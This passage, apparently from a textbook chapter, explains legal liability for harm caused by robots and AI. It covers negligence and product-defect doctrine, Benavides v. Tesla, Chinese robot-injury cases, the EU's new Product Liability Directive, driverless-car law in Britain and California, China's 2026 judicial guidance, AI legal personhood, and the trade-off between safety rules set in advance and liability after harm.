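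An operator who chooses a goal in order to avoid knowing the details is arguably at least as responsible as one who gives the order openly. Köbis and colleagues measured cheating, not blame, so we can't tell from their study whether other people would agree. The designer is involved too, for offering a dial with settings such as "maximum safety". The designer could instead make operators decide specific questions, such as whether the robot may use restricted doors, and have the ethical black box record the answers. This wouldn't make everyone honest, since about a quarter of the people who wrote explicit rules still cheated. But a manager who has to tick a box marked "keep filming patients who have refused" will probably think about it for longer than one who only turns a dial.

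## Who is legally liable

The manager who ticks that box may deserve blame, but a patient who wants compensation has to choose a defendant and a legal ground for suing them, then prove whatever that ground requires. The firm will probably reply that its robot worked as designed. How much that helps the firm depends on the ground she chose.

### What an injured person has to prove

To win a *negligence* claim, the patient must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person or firm would have been, and so caused her harm. She could sue the hospital for leaving one nurse with forty patients, or the firm for never testing what its camera did when no nurse confirmed a refusal. If both took reasonable care, her claim fails, however serious the harm.

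Under *strict liability*, taking care is no defence. The injured person only has to show that the defendant's activity or property caused the harm. Strict liability mostly applies to unusual dangers, such as blasting or keeping a tiger, and rarely to robots as such.

*Product liability* is somewhere between the two. The patient must prove that the product had a defect and that the defect harmed her, but in principle she needn't prove that the maker was careless. A robot has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own design, for example because a worker fitted the camera switch badly. It has a warning defect if the maker didn't explain a danger properly. It has a design defect if the specification is too dangerous, in which case every robot built to it has the same problem. Hirano, in *AI ネットワークと製造物責任*, calls the design defect the most important of these concepts.

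| Ground | What the patient must prove, besides harm and its cause | Effect of "it worked as designed" |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant was careless | Helps only if the design was reasonable |
| Manufacturing defect | This robot departed from its design | Defeats the claim |
| Warning defect | The maker gave no adequate warning | Suggests that the maker knew what to warn about |
| Design defect | The design was unacceptably dangerous | Concedes that the behaviour came from the design |
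| Strict liability | The law makes the defendant answer for this kind of risk | None |

The defence that the robot worked as designed is therefore strong only against a claim that something went wrong with that particular robot. It comes close to an admission if the patient claims the design itself was at fault, because the firm can no longer call the behaviour a rare accident. The patient still has to show that the design was bad.

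### When a design is defective

Many American courts ask whether a different design would have avoided a foreseeable risk at a reasonable cost. In a 1947 negligence case, Judge Learned Hand put the underlying idea as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if

$$B < P \cdot L$$

where $B$ is its cost, $P$ is how much it lowers the probability of harm, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose the camera could stop as soon as a patient asks, with an alarm to tell the nurses that her monitoring is off. The change costs 20 dollars a robot and prevents one unwanted filming for every hundred robots, which a court values at 10,000 dollars. The benefit is 100 dollars a robot, so the firm should have made the change.

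The firm's best argument is that $B$ includes more than the cost of parts. If nurses sometimes reach the alarm too late, and one patient in a thousand has a fall that costs 200,000 dollars as a result, this adds 200 dollars per patient. The true cost rises to 220 dollars, and the firm wins. This is the same moral question about the camera rule, but the patient now has to pay an expert witness to help her answer it.

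Other courts ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test is better for the patient, since most people expect a camera to stop when they refuse to be filmed. It is less useful when people have no clear expectations, for example about how a humanoid robot should fall.

Codified norms affect liability to different degrees. In American law, a design that violates a product-safety statute is normally defective with respect to the danger the statute addresses, but complying with the statute doesn't prove the design safe. A voluntary code such as the EPSRC principles is at most evidence of what a careful firm would do. The Chinese journal article *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应* proposes adding ethical norms to the test for defects and requiring the manufacturer to prove that its design was sound. Shifting the burden of proof would help the patient a good deal.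 The ethical test would be open to Müller's complaint about the EPSRC principles, because a designer couldn't tell which ethical demands had become legally binding.

### A delivery robot and a running child

In March 2024, a delivery robot in a restaurant in Chaozhou, southern China, knocked over a running child under four, cutting the child's left brow. The restaurant paid part of the medical bill and waived the meal charge, according to People's Daily (*孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？*, 2026). The family sued for just over 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 dollars), arguing that the restaurant had no safety signs and too little protection. The restaurant replied that its staff had repeatedly told the mother to watch her child.

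China's Civil Code requires anyone who runs premises open to the public to keep customers safe. The court held that the restaurant hadn't produced enough evidence that it had met this duty. It also found the child's guardian careless, and made the restaurant bear 50% of the loss.

The reported arguments were about whether the restaurant had taken enough care, not about the robot's design, so proof that the robot had worked as designed would have done little to help the restaurant. The judge later advised businesses to put up clear warnings, plan robots' routes sensibly, maintain the machines and train staff. An operator has to do all of this no matter how well the robot works.

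A case from March 2026 bears more directly on design. Four humanoid robots were performing martial arts in a shopping centre in Linyi when a boy climbed over the safety line and a robot's leg hit him. A man in the rental business told Legal Daily (*机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定*) that the robot couldn't stop a movement once it had received the command. His company paid all the boy's medical costs.

A robot that performs near children and can't stop mid-kick may have a design defect. Nobody had to argue the point because the rental company paid. Legal Daily found that most rental companies pay in such cases, to avoid disputes and keep their customers. Law professor Zhang Li told the paper that a maker should pay for a defective design or for failing to explain the limits on a robot's use. But if operators always pay first and never pursue the maker, the maker has little reason to add a way to stop the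 robot.

Proving a defect is also hard. In November 2025 a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the lip, and her parents took more than nine months to reach a settlement. A lawyer told Hu (2026, *机器人表演伤人，谁该负责？*) that the robot's manufacturer would owe nothing unless somebody proved a defect. He added that Chinese police issue a finding on responsibility after a road crash, but there is usually no such trusted third party to do this after a robot accident.

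### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

Tesla blamed McGee, who had kept his foot on the accelerator and so overridden the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs blamed Tesla's design, so their case didn't depend on a broken part. They argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for, had done too little to keep them watching the road, and had failed to warn them properly.

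In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the awards against Tesla were $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. McGee had settled separately.

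In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby group, supports Tesla and opposes a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not yet industry standard.

That objection has some merit, since a jury that has just heard about a death may overrate a feature nobody has tried. But if common practice were a complete defence, carmakers could all avoid liability by being equally lax about distracted drivers.

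Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The limit would be about $128 million if it is based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensatory award, but the existing punitive award would already be within the limit if it is based on the full $129 million.

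The verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer liable even when a human driver was plainly at fault and nothing in the car had broken. But this is only one verdict, and the appeals court could still overturn it.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive will still govern robots put on the market earlier, even if they injure someone in 2030.

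The new directive explicitly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users and how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. Izquierdo Grau (2026) observes in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* that the directive addresses the new criterion of continued learning only briefly. The directive's preamble does state that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

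On compensation, this answers much of Matthias's argument about learning machines. Firms still have a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. The defence won't help a firm whose engineers chose the dangerous behaviour.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Several rules make this easier:

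- If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence. If the firm doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.

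The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions, and the one about malfunctions doesn't help a patient whose robot worked as designed. American law has a similar bias toward cases where a product malfunctions. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

The patient would gain more from disclosure, because a specification that proves the robot was following its design also shows who chose the design and what they knew. A maker that pays her may then have trouble recovering the money from its AI supplier. Hirano points out that the maker may be unable to prove that the AI caused the harm, because nobody can see how it reached its output.

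Under the directive, a maker's liability also doesn't shrink when a third party, such as a careless driver, contributed to the harm. Had it applied in Benavides, Tesla would have owed all the compensatory damages and had to seek McGee's share from him, although European courts usually award far less than a Florida jury.

The directive may not help the filmed patient. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not a breach of privacy alone. Unless the filming made her ill, her better claim in Europe is under the GDPR, which allows compensation for distress. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a person must show that a breach caused actual damage, but that the damage needn't be serious. Her claim would normally be against the hospital, which could avoid liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. If the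 hospital had to pay, it could try to recover the money from the firm under their contract.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive, which might have made negligence easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally did so that October. Each country's own rules therefore still govern negligence claims.

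### Driverless cars in Britain and California

Britain separates compensation from punishment. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer, and whether the car worked as designed matters only for that claim.

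Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised car will have a company that answers to the regulator for how it drives. The person in the driving seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control, but must still respond to a request to take over. The company commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false safety information. All of Cruise's penalties were likewise for what it had told the authorities.

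To qualify as self-driving under the Act, a car must travel safely and legally, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. This definition allows for occasional errors, but a programmed rolling stop would be much harder to fit within it because the car would break the law whenever the programmed conditions were met. The Act became law in May 2024 but needs detailed regulations, and the government plans to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

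In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket, because a ticket has to be issued to a driver. Since 1 July 2026, a state law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead. The manufacturer must pass the notice on to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which controls the manufacturer's permits.

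The notice may achieve more than an ordinary fine would. A single ticket matters little to a company with thousands of cars, but the regulator can see from fifty notices about the same turn that the software needs to change. A violation by a car that worked as designed is therefore more concerning to the regulator than one caused by a faulty sensor. An injured person gets no money from the notice, however, and still has to sue.

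### The Chinese guidance

China has no general AI statute, so on 7 September 2026 its highest court, the Supreme People's Court, issued 24 articles on how judges should apply existing law to AI disputes (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). The articles create no new law but carry significant practical authority, according to Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

The guidance bases liability on fault by default. Judges consider how autonomous and transparent a system is, what its developer did to prevent harm, and how well its user could foresee and control the harm. Zhao reports that the court wanted to avoid discouraging a young industry with excessive liability.

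China's existing product rules already make producers and sellers liable for defective physical products. The legal scholar Sun Haoliang writes in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that judges should assess a defect by the product's nature and purpose, its capacity to learn and how much control the user has. A claimant who can't obtain evidence may ask the court to collect it.

The article on privacy fits the filming case almost exactly. Using AI to film a particular person's private activities violates their privacy unless another law allows it or the person has expressly agreed. The patient had not agreed, since she told the robot to stop. The firm's claim that the camera worked as designed would only confirm that the filming was not accidental. The article does not specify whether the hospital or the firm counts as the one who filmed her.

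For cars with driver assistance, a victim may sue both the driver and the maker if a defect and the driver's fault together caused the harm. *读懂最高法新规* (An, 2026) explains that each pays in proportion to their responsibility, or equally if the court can't determine their shares. Commentary from China's Supreme People's Court adds that suing both matters most when the driver can't pay and the insurance falls short. Judges may also order companies to hand over the car's event records.

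The guidance has no such rule for fully automated cars. The dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law told An that nobody is driving them, and that they are still so rare on Chinese roads that the court has little experience with them. According to Liu (2026), in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*, a draft revision of the road traffic law would penalize the manufacturer or importer for a traffic violation that happens while automated driving is active. Legislators gave the draft a first reading in late August, and it is not yet law.

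### Robots as legal persons

None of these rules lets anyone sue the robot. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider, in the long run, giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Because a robot has no money, the Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

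The American lawyer John Frank Weaver had made a similar case in a book, part of which appeared in Chinese as Weaver (2019), in *人工智能机器人的法律责任*. Weaver would have the machine itself pay, from insurance or a reserve fund, if the person supervising it was not at fault, nobody else caused the harm and the product had no defect. This would help a victim who might otherwise get nothing.

In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in AI, law and ethics objected that the Parliament's idea overestimated what robots could do and might let manufacturers escape responsibility. A company is also a legal person, but people own and run it. The only comparable people behind a robot would be those who already bear the liability. The worry about manufacturers seems the most serious, because a firm could register each robot as a person, give it a small fund and tell everyone the robot injures to claim from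 that.

Insurance can also cover the harm a robot causes without making the robot a legal person. In Britain, the insurer pays for an accident caused by an automated car, although the car is only property. Shi (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论*, sees no legal obstacle to making AI systems legal persons, with compulsory insurance in place of a company's capital, but sees no urgent need to do so while existing law is adequate.

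Liability is harder to assign when a machine has no owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship. When a ship's owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay for the harm it did. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that the law can split up, so a machine could face sanctions without having the right to vote.

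The comparison with a ship is persuasive for software that nobody can trace. It is less persuasive for a care robot, because somebody bought it, somebody maintains it, and a court can already seize it as its owner's property. The ship also had a resale value, which an old robot that has just injured someone may not have.

The idea of giving AI systems legal personality has made no headway in law. The European Parliament itself said in October 2020 that there was no need for it, and the Commission never proposed it. The US states of Idaho and Utah have passed laws against it. The Chinese guidance doesn't treat AI as a responsible party either. So when mock jurors assign a machine a share of the fault, a real court would have to assign that share to a person or organization.

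### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

All these forms of liability come after the harm. In a 1984 article, "Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety", the legal economist Steven Shavell asked when it is better to set safety rules beforehand. The threat of a lawsuit makes a firm careful only to the extent that it expects to pay. If $q$ is the chance that a victim successfully sues and $w$ is all the money the firm has, a firm that cares only about profit takes a precaution if

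$$B < P \cdot q \cdot \min(L, w)$$

A firm that applies Hand's formula only to the damages it expects to pay will take too few precautions, because some victims never sue and others lose. In the camera example, a 20-dollar change prevents 100 dollars of expected harm. If only one filmed patient in ten sues successfully, the change saves the firm 10 dollars, so it leaves the camera as it is. Courts can compensate by making firms they find liable pay more than the loss, which is one economic argument for punitive damages like those against Tesla.

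Shavell identified four factors that decide between liability and regulation. They point in different directions for a robot in somebody's home.

Firms usually understand the risks of their products better than a regulator does, which favours liability over regulation. A rule requiring every home robot to use a depth sensor, for example, might ban a better method that a firm was about to invent. But a regulator needs little expertise to require that a camera stop when someone tells it to. A regulator can also collect accident reports from every firm, while each firm knows mainly about its own robots.

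**Liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay.** A start-up with a million dollars has no more reason to prevent a fire that would cost five million than one that would cost a million, because it goes bankrupt either way. This favours setting rules in advance or making insurance compulsory, though insurance would be difficult for now. The lawyer who spoke to Hu said that Chinese insurers have almost no past claims from which to calculate premiums, and manufacturers may not want to share their data. Legal Daily reported that China's first payout for a robot of this kind, in April 2026, was 5,976.87 yuan for a rented robot that fell over.

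People may be less likely to sue over a home robot's deception or invasion of privacy than over a physical injury. If a robot breaks a man's arm, he knows what happened and probably who made the robot. If it films him or teaches him to depend on it, he may never realise, and a man with dementia may not remember. Each loss may also be too small for a lawyer to take the case. This is a strong reason to set rules on privacy and deception in advance rather than rely on lawsuits.

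Liability is cheaper to run than regulation, especially if home robots sell in the millions and rarely cause harm. Courts act only when somebody is hurt, but a regulator also has to check products that would never have hurt anyone. Inspecting every home would be impractical. Testing one copy of each model is much cheaper, but it won't reveal that a particular robot stands facing a bathroom.

For a home robot, the factors favour rules for a few things that a regulator can specify and victims may never notice, such as how the camera responds to a refusal and what the robot must record. They favour liability for hazards that vary from home to home, such as carrying hot soup past a sleeping dog. Shavell expected the best policy to combine the two, partly because a regulator can't know each firm's risks well enough to set a perfect standard. A firm that meets the legal minimum should therefore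 still be liable if it ignored an obvious further danger. Otherwise, it will stop looking for dangers once its robot has passed the test.
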